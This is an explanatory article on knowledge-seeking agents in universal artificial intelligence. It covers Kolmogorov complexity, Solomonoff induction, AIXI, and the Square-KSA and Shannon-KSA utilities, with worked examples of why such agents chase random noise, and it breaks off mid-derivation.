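# Knowledge-seeking agents that maximise Kolmogorov complexity, and Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity

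## What must one know about complexity, prediction and agents to follow the idea?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent that receives no reward and acts only to find out what kind of environment it is in. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau defined one in 2011. The model belongs to universal artificial intelligence, the study of how an agent with unlimited computing power should behave in a world it does not know. Most agents in that field maximise a reward. Without a reward, the question is how an agent should act when learning is its only aim.

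Any answer needs a measure of how much the agent has learned. Ring and Orseau base theirs on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces given data.

### Actions, observations and environments

At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, written h. The agent picks its next action from the history using a rule, which Aslanides (2017) calls a policy in *AIXIjs*, a software demonstration of such agents. The environment takes the history and the newest action and assigns a probability to each observation that might come next.

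Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next observation depends only on the last observation and the last action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops that assumption. In its setting, the agent may see only part of the environment, events long past may still affect what happens next, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

The simplest environments involve no chance. Each is a program that reads actions and writes observations. For example, in a room with a button and a lamp, the program could light the lamp whenever the agent presses the button. The agent sees the lamp but not the program, so it has to work out which program is running from its past actions and observations.

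### The shortest program for a string

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The program runs on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program.

Prefix Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), adds the requirement that programs be self-delimiting. The machine reads its program bit by bit from a tape with no end marker, so the bits must show where the program ends, and no valid program can be the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 11} meets this condition, but {0, 01, 10} does not, because 0 is the beginning of 01. If each self-delimiting program p of length |p| is given the weight 2^(−|p|), the weights add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as probabilities.

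A program that prints a string of 1,000 zeros needs the number 1,000 and an instruction to print zeros. Marcus Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an upper bound on the length of a number n's description: log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. For 1,000, this is about 17 bits plus the constant.

A record of 1,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that copies it out, which takes about 1,000 bits plus up to 20 more to mark the length. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, while 2^1000 records are possible, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program that short. But a record can look random and still have a short program, as the first 1,000 binary digits of π do.

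The choice of universal machine changes K by at most a constant. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so a program for one machine will run on another if the interpreter is placed before it. A string's complexities on the two machines therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, however long the string. That constant can be large in practice. Hutter suggests calling a programming system natural if its interpreter takes fewer than about 100,000 bits. A constant of that size would far exceed the difference in complexity between 1,000 zeros and 1,000 coin flips, so the bound is informative only for long strings.

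No program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first number whose complexity is at least a given m. The second program and m together describe that number in about 2 log m bits plus a constant. For large m this is less than m, which contradicts the number's complexity being at least m.

A computer can still approach K(x) from above. It runs all programs side by side, notes the shortest one that has printed x so far, and revises the figure whenever a shorter one finishes. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, since some short program that is still running may yet print x. (Incomputability has degrees, and this is one of the milder ones.)

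### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

An agent that does not know its environment needs beliefs about which one it is in. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that treats every program as a candidate explanation. It gives program q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is also the probability of producing q by flipping a fair coin for each bit. These weights form the universal prior, which favours simple explanations without ruling out any that a computer could run.

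The agent predicts with a weighted average of all the candidates, the mixture ξ. The probability that ξ gives to a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

ξ(h) = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that, given the actions in h, output the observations in h.

ξ takes the agent's actions as inputs, so it predicts what the environment will do but not what the agent will choose. The probability of the next observation is the total weight of the programs that fit the history with that observation added, divided by the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far.

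Three programs for the room with the lamp illustrate the update. Program A, 2 bits long, always keeps the lamp dark. Program B, 3 bits long, lights it at every press. Program C, also 3 bits long, lights it at every second press. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after scaling to add up to 1. When the agent presses the button for the first time, only B predicts light, so ξ gives light a probability of 1/4. If the lamp lights, the weights of A and C fall to 0 and B's rises to 1. If the lamp stays dark, B's weight falls to 0, and those of A and C rise to 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent had not pressed the button, all three programs would have predicted a dark lamp and the weights would have stayed the same.

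When environments contain chance, an observation rarely eliminates a candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the observation, then divides by the probability ξ assigned to it. In this version, an environment ν has prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities.

The main reason to trust such a predictor is a property called dominance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it for the universal distribution M, the version of ξ for an observer that takes no actions. If a machine with a description of ℓ bits gives a string probability P, then M gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) times P. So whatever the data, the probability M gives them is lower than that of any computable rival by at most a fixed factor.

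*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) gives a bound on M's prediction errors. If a computable process μ generates the data, the expected sum of M's squared errors over an endless sequence is at most ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant. For a process with a 500-bit description, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. This result applies to a predictor that only observes, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so its predictions about actions it never tries can stay wrong.

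### The coding theorem

Solomonoff's probabilities and Kolmogorov's program lengths turn out to be almost the same quantity. Let m(x) be the total weight of all programs that print x and then stop. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, states that

−log m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed constant for every x. A string with a complexity of 20 bits thus has a universal probability of about one in a million, give or take a constant factor.

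Half of this is obvious, since the shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, and so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). The less obvious half is that a string with no short program cannot have so many long ones that their weights add up to a large total. *The coding theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through a proof. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight found for each string. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of one half, the algorithm gives x a codeword of matching length. Kraft's inequality guarantees that there is room for all the codewords, and a decoder can recover x by repeating the procedure. So a string with a large total weight always gets a short description. In Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), that description is at most 4 bits longer than −log m(x), not counting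 the constant for the decoder.

The shortest programs therefore have nearly all of the weight in the belief. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), among the programs that print x, the share of the weight held by those at least k bits longer than the shortest shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k).

All this holds for finished strings. A history keeps growing, and the programs that matter for predicting it are those whose output begins with the data so far, whether or not they ever stop. For a history, K and −log M can differ by more than a constant. For example, one short program prints zeros forever, so for a sequence of n zeros, −log M stays below a constant however large n gets. K has no such bound, because a program that stops after exactly n zeros has to encode n, which takes about log n bits for most n.

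In general, K(x) and −log M(x) differ by at most a term of the order of the logarithm of the length of x, as Hutter records. Redefining complexity as the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x does not make the error constant. Levin conjectured that it would, but Gács refuted him, as Jürgen Schmidhuber recounts in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The gap still grows without limit for some sequences, though only logarithmically. For a history of a million binary observations, the logarithm of the length is about 20, so the error is small relative to a complexity of many thousands of bits but large relative to one of thirty bits. Any claim that equates −log ξ(h) with the Kolmogorov complexity of a history is subject to this error.

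### Planning ahead, and AIXI

Prediction alone does not choose an action. For that the agent needs a utility, a number u that tells how good each step of a history is, and a horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it adds utility up. It plans backwards. At the last step before the horizon it works out, for every history that could have led there, which action has the highest expected utility under ξ. It then moves one step back and does the same, now counting the value of the best continuation as well. In a formula, the value of a history is

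V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [u(hao) + V(hao)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, hao is the history with a and o added, and V is zero at the horizon. A plan of this kind can accept a poor next step for the sake of a better one later.

An agent without a horizon can postpone an action forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility under which the agent ought to act at some point but always does better by waiting one more step, so no optimal policy exists. Theorists avoid such cases with a finite horizon, or with a discount that makes distant utility count for less.

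AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that plans in this way with the universal prior as its belief and an external reward as its utility. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that, by construction, no other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments when those environments are weighted by the universal prior.

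That proviso greatly weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal, because the same weights define both the agent and the standard by which it is judged. Leike showed that an unlucky choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. If the prior gives enough weight to the hypothesis that any departure from one fixed routine ends in disaster, the agent never departs from it and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief. The choice of universal machine changes K only by a constant, but it can completely determine how an agent acts. Even with a reasonable prior, AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploration to increase its reward, which is too little in some environments.

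The planning formula works for any utility u, though. Aslanides calls an agent that computes u itself and needs no reward signal a utility agent. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), if u measures learning, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting disappears, because the agent's only goal is to explore.

### Surprisal, entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Three quantities from information theory can represent "learning" in such a utility. The first, the surprisal of an event, is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to it. In the room with the lamp, ξ assigned light a probability of 1/4 at the first press, so the lit lamp has a surprisal of 2 bits. A dark lamp, with a probability of 3/4, would have had a surprisal of 0.42 bits.

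Entropy is the surprisal expected before the event, calculated by multiplying each outcome's surprisal by its probability and adding the results. For the first press, this is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. If the agent leaves the button alone, the entropy is zero because the lamp is certain to be dark.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities. When the distributions are an agent's beliefs before and after an observation, the divergence is the information gain. To calculate it, one multiplies each possibility's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adds up the results.

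Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and sees it land heads. Its belief in the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its belief in the fair one falls to 1/3. The divergence is 2/3 · log(4/3) + 1/3 · log(2/3), or about 0.08 bits. The agent had expected heads with probability 3/4, so the surprisal of the same toss is 0.42 bits, most of which is not information about which coin it has.

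The two measures agree for the lamp because no program involves chance. Seeing the light raises the belief in B from 1/4 to 1, so the information gain and the surprisal are both 2 bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, make a corresponding distinction between entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents. Both kinds would press the lamp's button, because pressing it yields an expected 0.81 bits and not pressing it yields none.

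## What does it mean for an agent to maximise the complexity of its knowledge?

One way to measure how much an agent has learned is by how many environments it has ruled out. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turns this measure into a utility function. It compares four agents that plan with the same formula but value different things. The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, the goal-seeking agent values reaching a set goal, and the prediction-seeking agent values correctly predicting its next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent values having few environments that it has not ruled out.

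Suppose a belief ρ gives each environment program q a weight ρ(q). Ring and Orseau write Q_h for the set of programs consistent with the history h, those that reproduce its observations from its actions, and ρ(h) for the total weight of that set. The agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h).

The agent counts this utility once per plan, a fixed number of steps m after the current step t. Each step k gets a weight w(t, k), which is 1 if k − t = m and 0 otherwise. With m = 0, only the next observation matters. With m = 10, the agent plans for the state of its knowledge after eleven more observations, regardless of when it gains that knowledge along the way.

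Counting −ρ(h) only once makes sense because ρ(h) is already a running total. A program that has output one wrong observation never becomes consistent again, so a longer history can only shrink Q_h. If the prior weights add up to 1, then 1 − ρ(h) is the total weight of all the programs the agent has refuted since the start. An agent that summed −ρ(h) over all steps would count its early refutations again at every later step.

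In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau warns against confusing refuting environments with predicting well. An agent that aimed to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would be perfect from then on. The knowledge-seeking agent sees no value in the trap, because ρ(h) stops falling once all the surviving programs agree about what comes next.

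### From fewer environments to more complexity

Ring and Orseau add that when ρ is the universal prior, the agent "tries to maximize the Kolmogorov complexity of (its knowledge about) the environment". They state this in one sentence, without proof. The derivation is short, but one step has an error term.

With the universal prior, ρ(h) becomes ξ(h), the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all the programs in Q_h. Let ℓ(h) be the length of the shortest of these programs. Its weight is one term of the sum, so ξ(h) is at least 2^(−ℓ(h)), and therefore

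−log ξ(h) ≤ ℓ(h).

This direction holds exactly. If the agent reduces ξ(h) to 2^(−20), no program shorter than 20 bits can turn its actions into its observations.

The other direction is less tidy. For a growing history, the coding theorem holds only up to a logarithmic term, and the way the agent chooses its actions also matters. Suppose a program of r bits reproduces the agent's choices over a history of n steps. Then

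ℓ(h) ≤ −log ξ(h) + log n + 2 log log n + r + c,

where c does not depend on the history. With the rule for choosing actions fixed, the observations form an ordinary sequence, and the result for growing sequences applies to them. A program that prints this sequence and ignores its input belongs to Q_h, so ℓ(h) cannot be much larger. For a million steps, the two logarithmic terms come to about 29 bits. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent follows a rule that no program can compute, so r is then the length of some program that happens to reproduce the actions it took, and r may grow with the history.

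Apart from these errors, lowering ρ(h) means lengthening the shortest program that turns the agent's actions into its observations. The environment's own program stays the same, but the agent's observations determine more of it.

The observations are described given the actions, so the agent cannot raise its utility by acting erratically. Suppose it has learned that the lamp in its room never lights. Pressing the switch a thousand times at random moments produces a complicated list of actions, but the lamp stays dark every time, so ρ(h) does not change.

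"Given the actions" also has to mean that the program reads them one at a time and outputs each observation before it reads the next action. For example, if an environment emits random bits and the agent repeats each bit as its next action, then after 1,000 steps the list of actions contains every observation except the last. A program given the whole list at once could be very short, because it could copy nearly all the observations from the list. A program that must output them step by step needs about 1,000 bits, which matches −log ξ(h).

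### Four worlds and two actions

A small example lets us check the remark against the agent's choices. Suppose the agent knows it is in one of four deterministic worlds, whose programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. The programs are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, so the worlds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Action L turns on a light in the first world and does nothing in the others. Action R sounds a low bell in the first and second worlds, a high bell in the third, and no bell in the fourth. The agent takes one action and then counts its knowledge (m = 0).

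| Action | Worlds left | Probability | ρ(h) afterwards | Surprisal | Shortest program left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| L | second, third, fourth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| R | first, second | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.415 bits | 1 bit |
| R | third | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| R | fourth | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

L leaves a weight of 0.5 whatever happens. R leaves an expected weight of 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + 1/8 · 1/8, or 0.594. Ring and Orseau's agent prefers the lower expected weight, so it takes L.

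An agent that maximised complexity would use −log ρ(h) as its utility instead. L gives it exactly 1 bit. R gives it an expected 3/4 · 0.415 + 1/8 · 3 + 1/8 · 3, or 1.061 bits, so it takes R. Later papers call this agent Shannon-KSA and the agent with utility −ρ(h) Square-KSA, where KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent.

The two agents rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, because a history with a lower ρ(h) always has a higher −log ρ(h). They can disagree about gambles, where the size of the differences also matters. Compared with L, R offers a 1/4 chance of a better result and a 3/4 chance of a worse one. In weight, the better result improves on L by 0.375 and the worse one falls short by 0.25, so R is worse than L on average. In bits, the gain is 2 and the shortfall is 0.585, so R is slightly better.

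Ring and Orseau's remark therefore ranks histories correctly but misdescribes what their agent chooses. Error terms don't explain the mistake, since the example has none.

The names Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA come from the agents' expected utilities, which Aslanides writes out for a single observation in *AIXIjs*. Square-KSA's is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and Shannon-KSA's is Shannon's entropy. He calls both entropies. Ring and Orseau likewise describe their agent as maximising the entropy of its inputs, which is true if entropy has the quadratic form, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution differ.

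Aslanides also compares the two utilities at different probabilities. They are roughly the same, up to a constant, between 0.5 and 1, but differ for rare events. Square-KSA assigns almost the same utility to an observation with a probability of one in a thousand as to one with a probability of one in a million. Shannon-KSA assigns about 10 bits to the first and 20 to the second, and its utility has no upper bound. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that an optimal policy may not exist when a utility is unbounded above. A finite horizon and a finite set of possible observations avoid this problem, because the expected surprisal of one step is then at most the logarithm of the number of possible observations.

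The name Square-KSA covers two slightly different agents. In *AIXIjs* the utility depends on the probability of the latest observation, while the later survey uses the probability of the whole history, as Ring and Orseau do. For Shannon-KSA one can convert between the versions, because the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the history, but no such conversion exists for Square-KSA, because probabilities multiply. Suppose one plan leads to two successive observations with probability 1/2 each, and another leads to an observation with probability 1/4 followed by one that is certain. Both histories have probability 1/4, so Ring and Orseau's agent is indifferent. The step-by-step version scores the plans at −1 and −1.25, so it prefers the first, which spreads the surprise over both steps.

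Leike found that an entropy-seeking agent can go wrong even without chance. A program may stop producing output, so ξ's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, which distorts the entropy. In Leike's example, which has two environments and two actions, the more informative action has two possible observations with a probability of 0.05 each, which together contribute about 0.432 bits. The agent prefers the less informative action because its single observation, with a probability of 0.5, contributes 0.5 bits even if it distinguishes nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes the standard remedy, which is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1.

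### Whose complexity?

"The complexity of its knowledge about the environment" could refer to at least three quantities. The first is the complexity of the history, measured by −log ξ(h), the agent's total surprisal so far. The second is the complexity of the model, meaning the length of the shortest program that still fits the history. The third is the information the agent has gained about which environment it is in.

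A history's surprisal, −log ρ(h), always equals the information gain if every candidate environment is deterministic and the prior weights add up to 1. When the history refutes some programs, Bayes' rule divides the prior weight of each remaining program by ρ(h). The information gain is the average logarithm of the factor by which these weights rise. That factor is 1/ρ(h) for every remaining program, so the average is −log ρ(h). The surprisals in the table for the four worlds are therefore also the information gains. If the prior weights add up to less than 1, surprisal and information gain differ by a fixed amount.

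The complexity of the model tracks the other two quantities less closely. If L produces no light, the history has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the shortest remaining program is 2 bits long. The two figures match once a single program holds all the remaining weight. For example, both are 3 bits when R identifies the third world. Under the universal prior, infinitely many programs always survive, so the figures match only up to the error terms. An agent that maximised the expected length of the shortest surviving program would be indifferent between L and R, because both come to 1.5 bits. So even leaving ρ itself aside, the three quantities conflated in the slogan give two different answers to the choice between L and R.

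Information gain has two definitions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of several intrinsic motivations, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, while Leike and Aslanides use the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two have the same expected value, so they lead to the same plans, but they can differ widely for a single observation. The agent in the four worlds starts with an entropy of 1.75 bits. If L produces light, the entropy falls by 1.75 bits, to 0. If it does not, the entropy falls by only 0.25 bits, to 1.5. The average fall is 1 bit, and the divergence is 1 bit in both cases.

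The fall in entropy can be negative. Suppose an agent gives one world a probability of 3/4 and spreads the rest evenly over eight others, so its beliefs have an entropy of 1.56 bits. If it then rules out the most likely world, eight equally likely worlds remain and the entropy rises to 3 bits. The agent is less certain, although it has learned 2 bits as measured by the divergence. The divergence fits the idea of knowledge as elimination better, since the agent has ruled out a world that held three quarters of the probability.

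If the candidates include random environments, a history can be complex without telling the agent much about its environment. A thousand flips of a fair coin add about 1,000 bits to the complexity of the history, but "a fair coin" remains a short program and the agent soon has little left to learn about it. Ring and Orseau's candidates are all deterministic, so their agent treats each possible sequence of flips as a separate program with the results written into it, and the flips count as 1,000 bits of information about which program is running. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) later defined KL-KSA to avoid this.

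### How much there is to know

In a deterministic world, there is a limit to how much knowledge the agent can gain. The true program is consistent with every history the agent can experience, so ρ(h) can never fall below that program's weight. If the program has ℓ bits, its weight is 2^(−ℓ), and the agent can gain at most ℓ bits however long it explores. In the example, the limit is 3 bits if the fourth world is the true one and 1 bit if the first is. Under the universal prior, other programs that behave the same way raise the lower bound on ρ(h), so the limit is at most the length of the shortest program with that behaviour. Ring and Orseau use this lower bound to argue that their agent will not settle for observations it has written itself.

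The ceiling also limits how often the agent can be wrong. Suppose it always predicts the observation it thinks most likely. Whenever it is wrong, the observation that occurs had a probability of at most 1/2, so at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The weight starts at 1, so this can happen at most ℓ times before ρ(h) reaches its floor. If the world's program is 500 bits long, for example, the agent makes at most 500 wrong predictions.

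Leike and Hutter use the same reasoning to prove that the universal distribution M is not computable. If it were, a program could compute M's prediction at each step and output the opposite bit. M's probability for the resulting sequence would at least halve with every bit and so tend to zero. But a fixed program would generate the sequence, so M's probability for it could never fall below that program's weight. The argument also shows that no computable world can contradict M's prediction at every step.

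The agent's knowledge stays a little below the ceiling set by what the world contains, because the agent still gives some weight to programs that differ from the true one only in places it never visits or at times that have not yet come. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation can refute it until Tuesday, and afterwards the same hypothesis can be restated with a later date.

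How much an agent can learn depends on the world it is in. If a very short program generates that world, the agent soon runs out of things to learn, however skilfully it explores. It cannot move to another world, but it can choose which part of its own to observe. Given a room with a repeating light and a room with an intricate machine, it will in the long run spend its time on the machine, because observing the light yields few bits of information.

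By the dominance property, the surprisal of a history h in a stochastic environment μ is at most K(μ) − log μ(h), where μ(h) is the probability that μ gives to the observations. In a deterministic environment the second term is zero, so surprisal is at most K(μ). For a fair coin, the second term grows by one bit per flip, so total surprisal has no limit even when the environment's description is short.

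### What the choice of machine changes

Program lengths depend on the universal machine, so the weights do too. Suppose another machine gives the same four worlds programs of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits, so that no length changes by more than 2 bits. The weights become 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. L now leaves an expected weight of 0.781 and R leaves 0.375, so Square-KSA switches from L to R. Shannon-KSA still chooses R, which yields an expected 1.5 bits against 0.54 for L. The ceiling in the fourth world falls from 3 bits to 1.

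One attraction of knowledge-seeking agents, according to Aslanides, is that knowledge is an objective quantity, up to the choice of candidates and prior. The example shows that this choice can matter a lot when the worlds are small. For worlds with long programs, a difference of a few bits in the ceiling hardly matters, but the choice can still affect the order in which the agent tries things.

Leike showed that AIXI, a reward-seeking agent, may stick to one routine forever if its prior is bad enough. A knowledge-seeking agent in a deterministic world is partly protected from this because the ceiling limits any routine to a finite number of bits. Suppose its prior gives 99% of the weight to programs in which any departure from the routine blacks out all later observations. As the agent repeats the routine, the information it expects from continuing shrinks towards zero. Its doubts about departing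 do not shrink, because a surviving program's share of the weight is 2^(−|q|)/ξ(h), which never falls since ξ(h) never rises. If two surviving programs disagree about what a departure would reveal within the horizon, the agent will eventually depart because it expects to learn more that way, though a bad prior can delay this for a very long time.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proves a general result of this kind for a class of horizon functions. The result, strong asymptotic optimality, means that the gap between what the agent achieves and the best achievable in the true world shrinks to zero. Aslanides states the result for Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA in deterministic environments. The agent is compared with one that knows what each action will reveal but still scores itself by the original belief. For example, if the fourth world is the true one, the informed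 agent takes R at once and lowers ρ to 1/8, while Square-KSA takes L and lowers it only to 1/2.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it only compares the agent's policy with what other policies could achieve from the agent's current situation. Aslanides points out that every policy is asymptotically optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, since no other policy could do better from there. If the blackout in the example is real, the agent will find that out and learn nothing more.

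### What the choice of horizon changes

The agent needs a planning horizon or a discount, because without one it could have to compare one infinite total with another. In the four worlds, it can expect to learn 1.75 bits in total, the weighted average of the four program lengths. Under the universal prior, the corresponding average is infinite, even though the agent can learn only a finite number of bits in any one world.

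A longer horizon can remove the disagreement between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA. If the agent takes two actions before it counts its knowledge (m = 1), it can do both L and R, and together they identify the world in every case. The order makes no difference to either agent. In a world with more experiments than steps, the agents must still leave some experiments out, and they may again disagree about which.

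Counting knowledge only at a distance also lets the agent cross dull stretches. If an interesting room lies at the end of a corridor with a hundred uninformative steps, an agent with m = 0 has no reason to enter the corridor. With m = 200, the only drawback of the corridor is the time the agent could have spent learning elsewhere.

The same indifference to timing can stop the agent from learning anything. Suppose the four worlds also offer an action I, which does nothing, and the agent counts its knowledge after three actions (m = 2). It needs only two of them to identify the world, so it can idle at any point without changing the result. Ring and Orseau break ties alphabetically, and I comes before L, so the agent idles first. At the next step, the point at which it counts its knowledge has also moved one step later, so the same plans tie and it idles again. This repeats forever, with the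 agent always planning to identify the world later. The fault appears only when the agent has more steps than useful experiments, which cannot happen in a world with an endless supply of them.

Discounting breaks such ties. The agents in *AIXIjs* add up discounted utility over all future steps. With a factor of 0.99 per step, putting off an experiment by one step reduces its value to Shannon-KSA by 1%, so the agent acts at once. Discounting also makes the agent impatient, since three bits at the end of the hundred-step corridor are now worth only about 1.1 bits. Aslanides measures how far such an agent looks ahead by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the total weight remains. For a factor of 0.99 and a remaining fraction of 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. Knowledge that takes much longer to reach hardly affects what the agent does now, however complex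 that knowledge is.

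## Why does the agent chase noise, and what does its repaired version learn?

In a world without chance, a knowledge-seeking agent with a suitable horizon eventually discovers almost everything within its reach. Orseau proved this in 2011 and published a journal version in 2014. The guarantee fails if the world contains a fair coin, because the agent counts every flip as new knowledge and may keep flipping it forever. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter repaired the agent by giving it a utility that counts only information about which environment it is in.

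### A guarantee for worlds without chance

The 2011 theorem applies when the true world is deterministic and is among the agent's candidates. It shows that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best achievable result tends to zero. A weaker condition requires only that the average shortfall over time tend to zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

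No reward-seeking agent can meet the strong condition in every computable world. It can never rule out that an untried action leads to a larger reward, so it has to keep checking, and it gives up reward each time it does. A knowledge-seeking agent has no such conflict, because it values only knowledge.

To see why such a guarantee can hold, take an agent that values surprisal, discounts it by a fixed factor per step, and has a finite set of possible observations. Because ρ(h) never rises and has a floor, it approaches a limit. The combined weight of the programs that fit the history now but will fail later is exactly the difference between ρ(h) and that limit, so their share of the total weight shrinks to zero. The agent becomes nearly certain of what it will see if it follows its plan, and the surprisal it expects from that plan also tends to zero.

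The agent expects no other plan to yield more surprisal than the one it chooses, so the surprisal it expects from every other plan must also tend to zero. The true program's weight prevents the agent from being confidently wrong about a plan it never tries. For any plan, the true program predicts one particular series of observations, and the mixture ξ gives that series a probability at least equal to the true program's share of the weight, which never falls. When the expected surprisal is very low, ξ puts nearly all its probability on a single series. That series must be the true one, because the true one's probability under ξ cannot approach zero. So every plan would turn out as the agent predicts, and even an agent that knew the true program could not find a plan that yields much more surprisal.

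The argument requires the agent to carry out the plan it values. An agent that counts its knowledge only once, at a future time that keeps moving further away, can idle forever while planning to learn later. It expects to learn a lot from a plan it never executes, so the argument's second step and its conclusion both fail. The horizon must therefore be restricted, and Orseau's theorem holds for a class of horizon functions. A fixed discount factor avoids the problem because the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to change its plan.

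Orseau contrasts his agent with AIXI, which can converge to suboptimal behaviour. Suppose a button gives a reward of 0.5 at every press. An untried lever has a 5% chance of being good, in which case every pull gives 1, and otherwise it never gives anything. The agent discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. Pressing the button forever is worth 5. Pulling the lever once, and returning to the button if it gives nothing, is worth 0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · 4.5, or 4.775, so a reward-seeking agent presses the button. Pressing it provides no evidence about the lever, so the agent faces the same calculation at every step and never pulls the lever. If the lever is good, the agent forgoes half of the available reward forever.

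Shannon-KSA, which values surprisal, pulls the lever at once. It expects 0.29 bits from the lever and nothing from the button.

Orseau describes the knowledge-seeking agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction, which predicts but does not act, and AIXI, which acts but needs a teacher to define its rewards. He calls the agent completely autonomous because it needs no teacher.

### What a coin does to the guarantee

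Suppose the world also contains a fair coin that the agent can flip as often as it likes. With probability 1, no program generates the endless sequence of results. The true world is then missing from the agent's list of deterministic candidates, and ρ(h) no longer has a positive lower bound. Each flip rules out candidates that hold about half of the remaining weight, however many flips came before.

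Flipping the coin is also the best the agent can do if its observations are single bits. By the dominance property, the surprisal of any n binary observations can exceed n bits by at most a constant. Coin flips come within a small error of this limit. A lawful source falls short of it in the long run, because its total surprisal cannot exceed the length of its program. An agent that maximises the complexity of its history will therefore prefer the coin to any machine it can eventually understand.

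In his interview with MIRI, Orseau says the 2011 agent may stare forever at a detuned television. If the screen has 10,000 dots, each black or white at random, one frame has a surprisal of about 10,000 bits. A machine with a 500-bit program can provide at most 500 bits in total, so one frame of static is worth about 20 such machines to the agent.

More experience does not stop the agent from chasing noise. As it watches, its predictions for each dot approach 1/2, because the universal mixture learns to predict any computable random process as well as possible. The agent then expects a full bit from the next dot and receives about that much on average. Its beliefs about future observations are accurate, but its utility function rewards unpredictability as if it were knowledge.

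Static that only looks random would not hold the ideal agent. If the dots come from a generator whose program, including its seed, is 500 bits long, the whole broadcast contains at most 500 bits of surprisal. The ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it eventually predicts the static and turns to something else. The problem arises with true chance, or with data whose shortest description is too long for the agent to exhaust within its horizon.

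Square-KSA, the version closest to Ring and Orseau's original agent, has the same weakness. A coin flip with two equally likely results halves the expected ρ(h), which is the largest reduction possible from a single binary observation.

### Splitting surprise into information and noise

The expected surprisal of an observation has two parts, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* calls uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and noise in the environment. The agent should distinguish between them, and a short calculation separates them.

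Let w(ν) be the agent's current weight for environment ν, and let ν(o) be the probability that ν gives to observation o after the next action. The mixture's probability for o is the weighted average

ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o),

where the sum runs over the environments. The expected surprisal is the sum over observations of ξ(o) · (−log ξ(o)). Now replace the first ξ(o) by the weighted average, and write −log ξ(o) as log(ν(o)/ξ(o)) − log ν(o). This turns the expected surprisal into

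Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(o) · log(ν(o)/ξ(o)) + Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(o) · (−log ν(o)),

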